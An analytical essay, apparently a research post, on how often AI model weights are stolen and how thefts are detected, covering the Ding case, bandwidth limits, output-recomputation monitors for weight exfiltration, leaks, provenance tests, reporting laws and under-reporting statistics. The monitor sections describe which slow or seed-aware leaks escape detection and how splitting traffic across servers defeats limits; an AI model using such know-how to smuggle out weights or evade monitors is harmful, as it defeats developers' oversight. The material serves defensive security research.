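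On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files to another personal account. This time Google noticed, and an investigator questioned him within six days. Ding said he wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier uploads, and Google didn't find them. He resigned on 26 December.

Three days later, Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investors' conference in Beijing in November as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. Its investigators then searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, 587 days after the first and 241 days after the last.

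The logs had held the evidence all along, but no one checked them until the thief's public appearance prompted a search. If Google had kept its logs for only 90 days, which Mandiant describes as typical, the search would have reached back only to the end of September 2023 and missed every upload from the first campaign. A developer that keeps its logs for years can still discover an old theft if it has a reason to suspect one.

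The known size of the theft also grew, from more than 500 files in the first indictment to more than 1,000 in a second one in February 2025, according to the US Department of Justice.

Ding took no weights, as far as the public record shows. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, on the January 2026 verdict, says the stolen secrets concerned the design of Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together, and a card that connects them. RAND has pointed out that a developer can keep weights in a few guarded places, whereas know-how is spread across documents, code, messages and people's memories. Weights should therefore be easier to watch than the files Ding copied, so we can't assume that Google would also have taken 19 months to notice the theft of a model.

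The case also shows how hard it can be to say who benefits from a copy. The jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the judge threw out the espionage counts in August 2026 because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, but let the trade-secret counts stand. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding was sentenced to one year less a day.

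Ding is appealing. The US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Researchers can count the case as a theft from an AI developer with some confidence, but whether they also count it as a theft by a state depends on whether they follow the jury or the judge.

### Watching how much leaves

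A private key for bitcoin is 32 bytes long, too small for any measure of network traffic to pick out. The size of a weights file is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes. The largest version of LLaMA, a model Meta released to researchers in 2023, had 65 billion weights, which fill 130 gigabytes at two bytes each.

Even a very large file of weights can be stolen quickly. Over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, a terabyte takes a little over two hours to send, and the copy might be complete before anyone has read the first alert. A developer can lengthen this time by limiting how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights. If the file has size S and the daily limit is r, the theft takes at least S/r days. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a terabyte takes 100 days. The limit works even if nobody recognises the traffic as a theft,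 and it gives the owner more time to discover the intruder in some other way. Anthropic announced controls of this kind in May 2025.

The calculation depends on assumptions about the file's size and the ways it could leave. A thief might accept a compressed copy, which stores each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 makes the file a quarter of the size, usually with some loss of quality, and reduces the 100 days to 25. The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic of all the machines. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give the example of an intruder who controls 10,000 servers and needs only a ten-thousandth of the file from each. A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop an employee from carrying a drive out of the building, or protect a backup stored somewhere with weaker controls.

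A company that sells access to its model also has to let the servers that hold the weights send answers to customers all day. Rinberg and colleagues assume a model of one terabyte and 1,000 gigabytes of outgoing traffic a day. The company couldn't limit outgoing traffic to less than that without turning customers away. An intruder who controlled the servers and could use all of that traffic to smuggle out the weights would need about a day.

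### Recomputing the answers

The developer has an advantage here because it can work out what the answers should have been. A language model produces text one token at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token, and the server uses a random number to choose among them. If the developer fixes the seed, the value from which the server generates its random numbers, a second server with the same weights can repeat the calculation and find which token the first should have chosen. Someone who smuggles data out inside the answers has to change some of those choices, so the first server's answers will differ from the second's.

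Checking an answer also takes less server time than generating it, because the second server already has the finished text and can process all its tokens at once. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this is three to ten times as fast as generating the text.

Even honest servers sometimes produce different tokens, because small differences in how they round numbers can change the choice when two tokens are almost tied. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimated how likely an honest server was to produce each token, and calculated how much data an intruder could send while staying within normal variation. For a model with 30 billion weights, they reduced that amount to less than 0.5% of what the intruder could otherwise send. The one-day theft in their example would then take more than 200 days, and by then a newer model may have made the stolen one much less useful.

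The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the paper's abstract gives it as under 1% and its list of contributions gives it as 0.01%. If the rate applies to each token and false alarms are independent, an honest answer of 500 tokens would contain at least one false alarm about 99% of the time at a rate of 1% and about 5% of the time at 0.01%. Even at the lower rate, a service that gives a million honest answers a day would have false alarms in about 50,000 of them.

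Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tackled this problem by adding up evidence over many answers. (Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, is an author of both papers.) They found that between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one disagreement, depending on the model, so a disagreement alone means little. One at a point where the choice wasn't close is much more suspicious. Their monitor first measures how often such events occur in honest answers and takes a cautious upper estimate, q. It then starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

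1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the suspicious event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The monitor sets λ, the size of the bet, from earlier answers only.

Suppose q is 10% and λ is 2. Each answer multiplies the score by 2.8 if the event occurs and by 0.8 if it doesn't. If the server has not been compromised and the event occurs 10% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score has no tendency to rise. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200. If a compromised server raises the rate of the event to 30%, the score typically passes 200 after about 35 answers.

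The real monitor averages seven such scores, each for a different definition of a suspicious event, and raises the alarm when the average reaches 200. Including a 0.5% chance that the initial measurements were misleading, the probability of any false alarm is at most 1% over the monitor's whole life, which is much more useful than a limit of 1% per token.

In the tests, the monitor raised no false alarms and caught every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. An intruder who knew the seed was harder to catch. On one model with 32 billion weights, the monitor always caught a leak of about 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On another with 30 billion, it missed a slightly faster leak in every trial of 250 answers, because the outputs of honest servers running that model differed more often, which made the leak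 harder to detect.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that a leak this slow might delay a theft of weights but wouldn't prevent the theft of a small secret. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a 256-bit private key takes about 8,500 tokens, or some thirty answers of the length used in the tests. Leaking a terabyte of weights takes roughly 270 trillion tokens. At four bytes of text per token, that would take about three years of the traffic that Rinberg and colleagues assumed, and the intruder would have to control all of it.

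A real monitor would also have far more than 250 answers. But the extra answers would help only if the attack made suspicious events more frequent than the monitor allows for honest servers. In the tests, that allowance was based on 125 answers per model. A large developer could use millions and set it more tightly.

Both methods need a second server that the developer can trust, because the comparison is meaningless if the intruder controls both. The 1% guarantee holds only if future questions, the model and the software stay similar to those used for the initial measurements, so the developer may have to repeat those measurements after an update or a change in what customers ask. The checks also cover only data that leaves inside answers, so they would miss weights copied from a backup or from the systems used for development.

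### Leaks that someone published

If the owner doesn't notice the copy being taken, the thief or somebody else may still reveal it. The simplest way is to post the weights on the internet, which is how every widely known leak of weights was revealed.

In October 2022 intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-written stories and images, and its image models soon appeared online. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023. Meta had given it only to approved users such as researchers and government officials. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* reports that a user called "llamanon" posted a link to two versions of the model on the message board 4chan. Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's own page for the project to "save bandwidth". Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a report that called the LLaMA leak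 the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary model.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model named Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of a model from the French developer Mistral. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an older model.

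Only the NovelAI leak is known to have begun with a break-in at the developer. Mistral had given its weights to the customer whose employee leaked them, and so many people had legitimate copies of LLaMA that it could be leaked without hacking Meta. Neither case belongs in a count of intrusions, though both show how quickly the public notices once a file is online. Both also involved people who wanted others to have the model, a motive that a thief seeking an advantage over others would lack.

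As of early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not publicly confirmed any theft of their leading models' weights. In April of that year, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model the company had released only to selected organisations. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (attacksurfaceai) attributes this to access that a contractor had been given, while *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) mentions reports that the group guessed where the model was. "Leaked" is misleading if the group only used the model. Anthropic can stop someone from using a model on its own computers by closing their account, but that wouldn't stop someone who had a copy of the weights.

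The other incident was a test. In September, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Private code is valuable to an intruder, but it isn't the model weights.

### Testing whether one model comes from another

A thief might also sell a service that runs on the copy. The developer could then test the suspect model for knowledge or mistakes that only its own model should have.

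A model's behaviour has revealed a copy at least once, in a dispute over weights that anyone could download. In 2024 a group of students released a model called Llama3-V, which turned out to be very similar to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The Chinese team had trained their model to read ancient writing on bamboo strips, using scans they had never published. Llama3-V could also read the strips, and it made the same kinds of mistakes. The students apologised and withdrew it.

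Similar answers are usually weaker evidence than that, because a rival can imitate a model without having its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a model's answers to many questions and trains its own model on them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* describes research on whether two later Chinese models had learned from American models' written reasoning, which the researchers called "suggestive but inconclusive". A service that answers like Claude may therefore have learned from Claude's answers, and a developer that suspects theft has to rule this out first.

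Comparing two models' weights can show whether one was copied from the other. Training starts from random numbers, so models that start separately are unlikely to have their internal units in the same order. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford compared two models unit by unit, then repeatedly shuffled one model's units and compared them again. If the original order matches far better than almost every shuffled one, the models very probably share an origin. The tests correctly identified all the related pairs among 21 openly available models, and still worked after one model in a pair had been trained further. Zhu's group also developed a test for models that someone has rearranged to hide their origin. A distilled model that began from its own random numbers should pass as independent, so these tests can distinguish copied weights from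 imitated answers.

But the developer can run those tests only with the suspect model's weights, which a thief who sells a service will keep private. Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues, also at Stanford, proposed a test in 2025 that doesn't need the weights. A model tends to memorize text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. The developer knows the random order in which its own model saw the training texts, and can check whether the suspect model's memorization follows that order. There is no reason for an unrelated model to show this pattern. The researchers tried the test on more than 40 models known to be derived from others. In all but six cases, a match as close as the one they found would occur by chance less than once in 100 million times. The test requires the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to given texts, which many commercial services don't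 reveal.

To use any of these tests, the developer must already suspect a particular model and be able to obtain its weights or query it.

### A copy that stays private

A state could run stolen weights on its own computers and use them to find flaws in software or sort through intercepted messages. It wouldn't need to publish anything or take on customers, so nobody outside could query the model. Running it would use a lot of electricity, but so would running the state's own models on the same machines.

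The developer would then depend on people who know about the copy to reveal it. The best-known precedent is Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who began passing thousands of documents to French intelligence in 1981. The documents described a Soviet programme to collect Western technology that was much larger than Western governments had realised. Many of the companies it had taken from presumably did not know. France told the United States that summer, but the public learned about it only years later.

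Intelligence agencies may also discover a copy by spying on the thief. They often have good reason to keep quiet, because a public accusation could reveal how they found out. An agency might warn the developer in confidence, or tell nobody outside the government. In either case, the theft would be missing from any count based on public information.

How likely such a theft is depends partly on the developers' defences. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five security levels. That level is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not the most capable states. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said that neither had fully reached the third level. Anthropic acknowledged in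 August 2026 that its defences weren't sufficient against sophisticated insiders or governments using advanced techniques.

RAND's levels describe how hard the weights are to steal, and a company that is poor at keeping a state out could still be good at detecting that it had broken in. But an intruder who can get past a company's defences can probably also get past some of its monitoring. Rosen proposes, among other remedies, cutting systems off from outside networks and letting fewer employees reach sensitive information. Both would reduce the number of ways out that the developer has to watch, but they would also slow work on new models.

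### What developers must report

A developer that discovers its model weights have been stolen may have to report the theft to a government. Two American states and the European Union have rules for this, which differ most in whether someone must be hurt before the developer has to report.

| Rule | When a theft of weights counts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | If it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police |
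| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | On terms close to California's | 72 hours | An office within the Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice | If it is a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days after learning of it | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It lists the unauthorised copying of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the copying results in death or bodily injury. A developer that knows a spy has copied its weights and is quietly using them therefore has no duty to report the theft under that part of the law if nobody is hurt. The law also requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but the public can't learn from this whether those protections have failed.

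The bill that New York's legislature originally passed, in June 2025, went further. It covered thefts of weights that provided evidence of an increased risk of serious harm, even if no such harm had occurred yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The final version kept the shorter deadline, but that matters little for thefts the law doesn't require anyone to report.

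The European code is the broadest of the three, because it lists the theft of weights among serious cybersecurity breaches and doesn't require an injury. It is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, but Meta refused. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, whether or not they signed the code, but the Act is less specific about stolen weights.

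Every deadline starts when the developer learns of the incident, so none of them would have revealed the CIA's loss any sooner. The reports go to officials, not the public. California exempts them from its public-records law but requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymized summary each year, starting in 2027. The summary may combine all kinds of critical safety incidents, and if it does, an estimator couldn't tell whether anyone had reported a theft of weights.

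## Should an observed rate be scaled up?

Known thefts of leading AI models' weights are too few to give a rate, so an estimator might instead use the rate of thefts from large cryptocurrency exchanges. Raising that rate to allow for weight thefts that may never become public would be a mistake. A count needs raising only for the thefts it misses, and a list of coin thefts from large exchanges probably misses few, because those thefts usually become public.

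### Correcting a count

Let λ be the true rate, meaning successful thefts per firm per year whether or not anyone knows about them. Let d be the chance that a theft becomes known. Then:

observed rate = λ × d

λ = observed rate ÷ d

In an invented example, a record lists four thefts in 200 firm-years, or 0.02 per firm-year. If the record covers spying, it might include only a quarter of the thefts (d = 0.25). The true rate would then be 0.08 per firm-year, or sixteen thefts, twelve of them unknown. If it covers coin thefts and was compiled from the ledger, it might include 95% of them (d = 0.95), and the true rate would be about 0.021.

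A low d also makes the estimate of the true rate less certain. If the estimator has set d too high by 0.05, the true rate behind the ledger record is 0.022 instead of 0.021, but the rate behind the spying record is 0.10 instead of 0.08. Four thefts is also a small sample, so the usual 95% interval for the observed rate runs from about 0.005 to 0.05. Dividing by 0.25 widens it to 0.02 to 0.2.

Epidemiologists make the same correction when they estimate how many people have had a disease. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which 90% of infected people have symptoms, 60% of those seek medical care, and the health system reports 55% of those who do. Multiplying the three gives a d of about 30%, so each reported case stands for roughly 3.4 infections. The theft of a file goes through similar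 stages, since the owner has to notice it and then disclose it.

Gibbons and colleagues write that a factor calculated by comparing a community survey with official notifications can correct other notification figures, but not laboratory data, because a different share of cases reaches the laboratories. *New Methodology for Estimating the Burden of Infectious Diseases in Europe* adds that these factors vary by disease and should ideally vary by country too.

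Crime statisticians also fit each correction to the record it is applied to. *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020* (Haslam, Acres and colleagues, 2026) compares crimes on official record in England and Wales with estimates of all crimes, which came mostly from a household survey. The last column below is one divided by the paper's multiplier.

| Crime against individuals | On official record | Estimated total | Multiplier | Implied d |
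|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 673 | 673 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Robbery | 81,293 | 164,612 | 2.02 | 50% |
| Fraud | 312,040 | 3,675,000 | 11.78 | 8% |
| Cybercrime | 26,215 | 876,000 | 33.42 | 3% |

The homicide multiplier is 1 because the statisticians assumed that the police learn of every homicide. The multiplier for vehicle theft is only 0.71 because the police also record thefts from businesses, while the survey covers only households. So a multiplier depends on which two sources the statisticians compared, as well as on how much of the crime goes unreported. The cybercrime figure can't be applied to businesses, because Haslam and colleagues had no data covering both reported and unreported cybercrime against businesses.

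They tell analysts to apply the multiplier to police figures but to use survey figures directly. Survey figures already include crimes that victims never reported to the police, so multiplying them would count those crimes twice.

### Correcting for the wrong record

Suppose the estimator uses the ledger's rate of 0.02 a year as a starting rate for thefts of model weights. The estimator thinks only a quarter of weight thefts would become known, and concludes that the true rate must be four times as high, or 0.08 a year.

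The error is in the choice of d. The value of 0.25 applies to a record of weight thefts, but the estimator took the count from the ledger, where d is 0.95. The corrected starting rate is therefore 0.02 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.021. Multiplying by four would make sense only if twelve more exchanges had lost their coins without anyone finding out.

If a country were much like England and Wales, with the same population, but its police kept no records, a reasonable first guess would be that it also has about 673 homicides a year. The missing records would be no reason to guess 2,700, because they aren't evidence that more people are killed.

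The lack of a public trace does affect how many weight thefts we would hear about. At a true rate of 0.02 and a d of 0.25, we would hear of 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005 thefts per developer per year. Over 200 developer-years there would be four thefts, and one of them would become public. An estimator who scaled the rate up to 0.08 would expect 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02 known thefts per developer per year, the same as the rate at the exchanges. Scaling up therefore assumes that the public hears of stolen weights as often as it hears of stolen coins, which contradicts the reason for scaling up.

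The opposite mistake is to treat a lack of observed thefts as proof that none have happened. The Washington Times (2024) reported a second-hand example from Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, who said a security official at an AI lab wasn't concerned about Chinese theft because the lab had seen no models emerge in China that resembled its own work. But the lab wouldn't see such a model if the thief kept the stolen copy private.

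The absence of publicly known thefts is only weak evidence that thefts are rare. Suppose the leading developers have between them had 20 firm-years in which someone might have stolen their weights, and no theft has become public. If d is 0.25, the chance of this is about 90% at a true rate of 0.02 thefts per firm-year and about 67% at a rate of 0.08. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 57%.

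### What published forecasts measure

Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that an analysis based on detected operations would underestimate how often advanced attacks happen. That is a reason to scale up a count of detected spying, and RAND rightly applies it only to that kind of count.

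RAND's estimates don't need to be scaled up for undetected thefts. RAND asked experts to score, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation by a given type of attacker was to succeed with a given method, and the scores already cover success whether or not anyone notices. They aren't yearly rates, however. RAND points out that many attempts make at least one success more likely, so turning the scores into a rate would require an estimate of the number of attempts.

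A forecaster can also treat the theft and its discovery as separate events. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) describes China stealing the most advanced American model in early 2027 and assumes that the US government finds out within a month. A reader who thinks a month is too optimistic can change that assumption without changing the estimated chance of the theft.

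Prediction markets need more care because someone has to be able to settle the bet. A market on the forecasting site Manifold about stolen model weights pays out only if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses such a theft before 2027. Its price is therefore a forecast of known thefts, λ × d, so dividing by d is correct here.

The price was 41% in May 2026, with seven months to go. If thefts become known at a steady rate, a 41% chance of at least one corresponds to an expected 0.53 known thefts. Four companies over seven months make 2.3 firm-years, so the price implied about 0.23 known thefts per company per year. Dividing by a d of 0.25 gives about 0.9 successful thefts per company per year.

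Few people would defend that number. The traders may have thought disclosure much more likely than 25%, or the price may have been wrong, as prices in small play-money markets often are. One automated trader's estimate of 18% still implies about one theft per company every three years at the same d. By early December, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had disclosed no such theft. This is evidence against the 41%, but much weaker evidence against a theft having happened.

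*Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights*, a forecasting question that runs until 2030, has a stricter condition because somebody must also name the thief. If d is 0.25 and investigators publicly name the culprit in half of known thefts, only one Russian theft in eight would count, so a low forecast is compatible with a good deal of Russian theft.

### Would thieves steal more if nobody could see them?

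Silence might still change how often thefts happen, by changing what thieves and defenders do. Any such effect is a reason to adjust the borrowed rate, but its size depends on their behaviour, and there is no reason for it to equal 1/d. (Motives and the quality of defences also differ between exchanges and AI developers, which may call for an adjustment of its own.)

The most obvious effect is on punishment. Suppose a thief has a chance p of success, a prize worth V, and a cost c for making the attempt. Let r be the chance that someone identifies the thief and F the damage this would do to them. A thief who weighs these things goes ahead if

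p × V > c + r × F

With invented values of 0.2 for p, 100 for V and 5 for c, the left side is 20. The value of r might be 0.9 for a theft of coins and 0.05 for a silent copy. For a thief with little to fear, whose F is 10, the right side is 14 for the coins and 5.5 for the copy, so the thief attempts both. For a thief whose F is 50, the right side is 50 for the coins and 7.5 for the copy, so the thief attempts only the copy.

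North Korea seems willing to be identified as the thief. Martin (2026), in *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*, reports that two tracing firms blamed it with high confidence within a day of the theft. Earlier accusations hadn't stopped it, and according to UN investigators cited by Greig, much of the stolen money pays for missile programmes already under sanctions. A group that steals this openly can't have many hidden thefts to add to the observed count.

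Other thieves, such as a government that wants to keep its trade and diplomatic relations or an employee with a career, have more to lose. They might never rob an exchange but be quite willing to copy a file. Such thieves hardly appear in the exchange record, which is the best reason to think that the true rate for weights could be higher. Their absence is a reason to estimate how many there are and how often they would succeed, neither of which the ledger can show.

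Staying hidden also limits what a thief can do with stolen weights. Companies froze or intercepted 45% of what the Binance thief took, but the thief could spend the rest even though everyone knew it was stolen. Someone who sells a service based on stolen weights risks exposure. Banerjee suggests in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a developer could train its model to react to a secret phrase, then type the phrase into a suspect service and see whether the model reacts. A thief who wants to stay hidden may have to give up selling such a service, which makes the weights worth less to a criminal but not to a state that wants them for its own use.

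An undetected thief can also steal more than once. If an intruder stays for 400 days and the developer finishes a new model every six months, the intruder might copy three models. A rate of 0.02 break-ins a year would then give 0.06 thefts a year if each copied model counts as a theft, but still 0.02 if each robbed developer counts once. The estimator has to decide which to count before borrowing a rate. Exchange thieves also return. The group that lost its access to Binance in June was back by September, and the exchange record already includes any thefts that result from such persistence.

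Defenders may also learn less if they don't know what they have lost. The lab official in Harris's account is an example, if the account is accurate. In Dean's scenario, the government helps the leading American company improve its security partly because the Chinese theft is discovered. Without that discovery, the help might have come later.

At 0.02 thefts a year, a firm would wait an average of 50 years for its first, so it can learn more from other firms' losses than from its own. Together, forty firms with that rate would suffer a theft every 15 months on average. If every theft becomes public, the other firms hear of one that often, but if only a quarter do, they wait an average of five years for each warning.

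Exchanges have had many warnings, with mixed results. Binance caught 57 North Korean attempts in 2026, some of which used fake job offers and malware disguised as developer tools. It then lost $6.3 billion to an attack that, as Greig notes, resembled dozens of others over the previous five years. Binance said it lost time during the theft because it had to work out on the spot how to revoke the intruders' access, even though the Bybit theft had shown twenty months earlier how fast coins can leave. Afterward, it rebuilt or replaced the affected systems and tightened controls on devices. Defenders do seem to learn from visible losses, but so slowly that the theft rate might not rise much if losses were hidden.

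### Large files and patient intruders

There is also reason to expect fewer thefts of weights, because a large model's weights can take far longer to smuggle out than a key. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models the thief's chance of success as the chance of escaping detection on every day of the transfer, so a longer transfer is less likely to succeed. If defenders had a 1% chance of noticing each day (an invented figure), a 100-day transfer would succeed about 37% of the time. A borrowed rate of 0.02 would then fall to about 0.007, if weight thieves did as well as exchange thieves in every other respect.

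That condition is doubtful. The size of a key has little effect on how hard it is to steal coins, because exchanges keep most of their keys offline, whereas model weights have to sit on servers that handle customer requests. A developer that doesn't limit outgoing traffic also loses most of the protection that the weights' large size provides.

The theft is harder because the file is large, and many thefts that leave no trace involve small files. Dean compares two terabytes of weights with one kilobyte of the most important research secrets, and expects the secrets to be much harder to defend. If leaving no trace itself made theft less common, the secrets should be stolen less often too.

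Patience might also help defenders, because an intruder who spends months inside a network gives them months to notice. They may be getting better at noticing. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases in 2025, up from 43% in 2024, though those cases exclude intrusions that nobody noticed.

The time a spy spends inside the network also has to come before the copying if it is to help the developer prevent the theft. If a spy copies the weights on the ninth day and then stays for a year, the developer had nine days to prevent the theft, as many as Binance had after intruders took over its wallet developers' computers. Discovering the spy in the following months may prevent another theft, but the weights have already been copied. Exchange thieves also spend six to eight weeks inside, by SEAL's estimates, and the theft rate observed for exchanges already reflects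 whatever chances that gave their victims. The rate for weights would be lower on this account only if spies took longer than that to reach the file.

For a state that wants a frontier model for its own use, the low risk of punishment probably matters more than the size of the file, unless the developer strictly limits outgoing data. For a criminal who would have to sell the model, the file size and the risk of exposure probably matter more. An estimator could reasonably adjust the borrowed rate upwards for the state and downwards for the criminal.

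### Coins that intruders reached but never took

One upward correction to the rate observed on a blockchain is justified, because the blockchain doesn't record intruders who could have moved an exchange's coins but left them alone. A spy might do that to stay hidden. The same spy wouldn't have that reason to leave a file of model weights alone, because copying the file needn't reveal anything.

The ledger rate should therefore be higher when the estimator wants to know how often intruders reach the prize. If s is the share of such intruders who take the coins, then

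rate of reaching the coins = observed rate ÷ (d × s)

If the observed rate is 0.02 a year and d is 0.95, the scaled-up rate is about 0.023 a year when s is 0.9 and about 0.042 when s is 0.5. Even the lower value of s only about doubles the rate.

For thieves who want money, s is probably close to one. It could be much lower for spies, but a spy who wants customer records is unlikely to end up in an exchange's wallets. The 57 attempts that Binance stopped don't help us estimate s, because we can't tell what those intruders would have done if they had reached the coins.

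Some intruders who reach a file of weights won't take it either. Moving a terabyte could set off an alarm, and a spy who values access to a developer's messages might not risk losing that access. Dividing by s gives the rate at which intruders reach the prize, so the estimator would still have to multiply that rate by the share who copy the weights.

### New thefts and current compromise

An intruder's silence has a much bigger effect on the chance that one is inside a firm right now than on the rate of new intrusions. Gibbons and colleagues make the equivalent distinction for disease, between the rate of new infections and the total number of infections. A disease that lasts for years can be common even if few people catch it each year.

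For intrusions, the relation is

average number of intruders inside = new intrusions per year × average time inside in years

Suppose 100 firms suffer a total of ten new intrusions a year. If intruders stay for seven weeks, about as long as SEAL's average for cryptocurrency thefts, an average of 1.3 intruders will be inside the firms at any moment. If they stay for the nearly 400 days that Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives for the BRICKSTORM spying campaign, the average will be 11. The number of new intrusions is the same in both cases, so finding eight times as many intruders at one group of firms as at another doesn't show that the first group was easier to break into.

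The calculation requires the mean time intruders spend inside, but security companies often publish the median, which can be far lower when a few intruders stay for years. Medians also move when the mix of cases changes. Mandiant's median rose in 2025, and the company thinks this was probably because its cases included more espionage and more North Koreans working at companies under false names. The rise doesn't show that any particular kind of intruder became harder to find.

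An insurer that covers thefts during the coming year mostly needs the rate of new thefts. A developer about to put a new model on its servers also needs to know how likely it is that an intruder is already inside, because that intruder could copy the model on its first day. Suppose intruders able to copy the weights get in at a rate of 0.02 a year and stay for 400 days. The chance that one is already there is about 2.2%, and the chance that another arrives during the model's first year is about 2%, for a total of roughly 4%. If such intruders stayed for only seven weeks, the total would be about 2.3%, so longer stays can nearly double the risk to a particular model even if break-ins are no more frequent.

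Stolen copies of a model stay in use after the intruders who took them are removed, so losses accumulate. At 0.02 thefts per developer per year, about 10% of developers would have lost at least one model after five years, even if only about 2% had an intruder inside on any given day.

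## Estimating the share of thefts that stay hidden

To estimate the true rate of espionage, we divide the rate of known thefts by d, the share of thefts that become known, but we can't work out d from the count of known thefts alone. Suppose the public knows of five thefts in 200 firm-years. Thieves may have succeeded five times and been found out every time, or succeeded 50 times and been found out one time in ten. We would expect to hear of five thefts in either case.

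More data on recorded thefts doesn't help to estimate the share that stay hidden. Brazil's tuberculosis records have the same problem, and *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) sets out the mathematics. If true cases occur at random (a Poisson process) at a rate λ, and each has the same independent chance d of being recorded, then recorded cases also occur at random, at a rate λ × d. A high λ with a low d therefore produces the same average count, and the same scatter from year to year, as a low λ with a high d if λ × d is equal. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) contains a short proof. According to *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (2020), the same problem generally arises with infectious diseases, even though each case can cause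 others.

A rising count is just as ambiguous, because it doesn't necessarily mean more theft. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) cites research showing that recorded data breaches in the United States grew substantially after states began to pass notification laws. Some of that growth presumably came from more disclosure.

Stoner and colleagues describe two solutions. One is to include some places where the records are known to be complete, and the other is to use outside evidence about d. For example, the World Health Organization had estimated that Brazil's system detected between 84% and 91% of tuberculosis cases in each year from 2012 to 2014. The records for large cryptocurrency exchanges are nearly complete, but only for thefts of coins. Estimating espionage requires outside evidence.

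### The parts of d

It is easier to find evidence about d after splitting it up. Let n be the chance that the owner notices a theft, r the chance that an owner who has noticed it tells the public, and o the chance that outsiders reveal it. A theft stays hidden only if both routes fail, so if the routes are independent,

d = 1 − (1 − n × r)(1 − o)

The first row below is an invented case of spying, and the fourth is an invented case of theft on the ledger. The other rows change one number at a time.

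| Case | n | r | o | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| Spying, if owners noticed every theft | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| Spying, if outsiders could see it as well as a ledger theft | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| Ledger theft | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Ledger theft, if outsiders could see it no better than spying | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

The ledger raises d mainly by raising o. Without the outsiders' view, d for a coin theft falls from 0.95 to 0.55, even though the owner always notices. Giving outsiders the same view of spying would raise its d to 0.92, even if owners still missed half the thefts. Perfect monitoring by owners alone would raise it only to 0.46.

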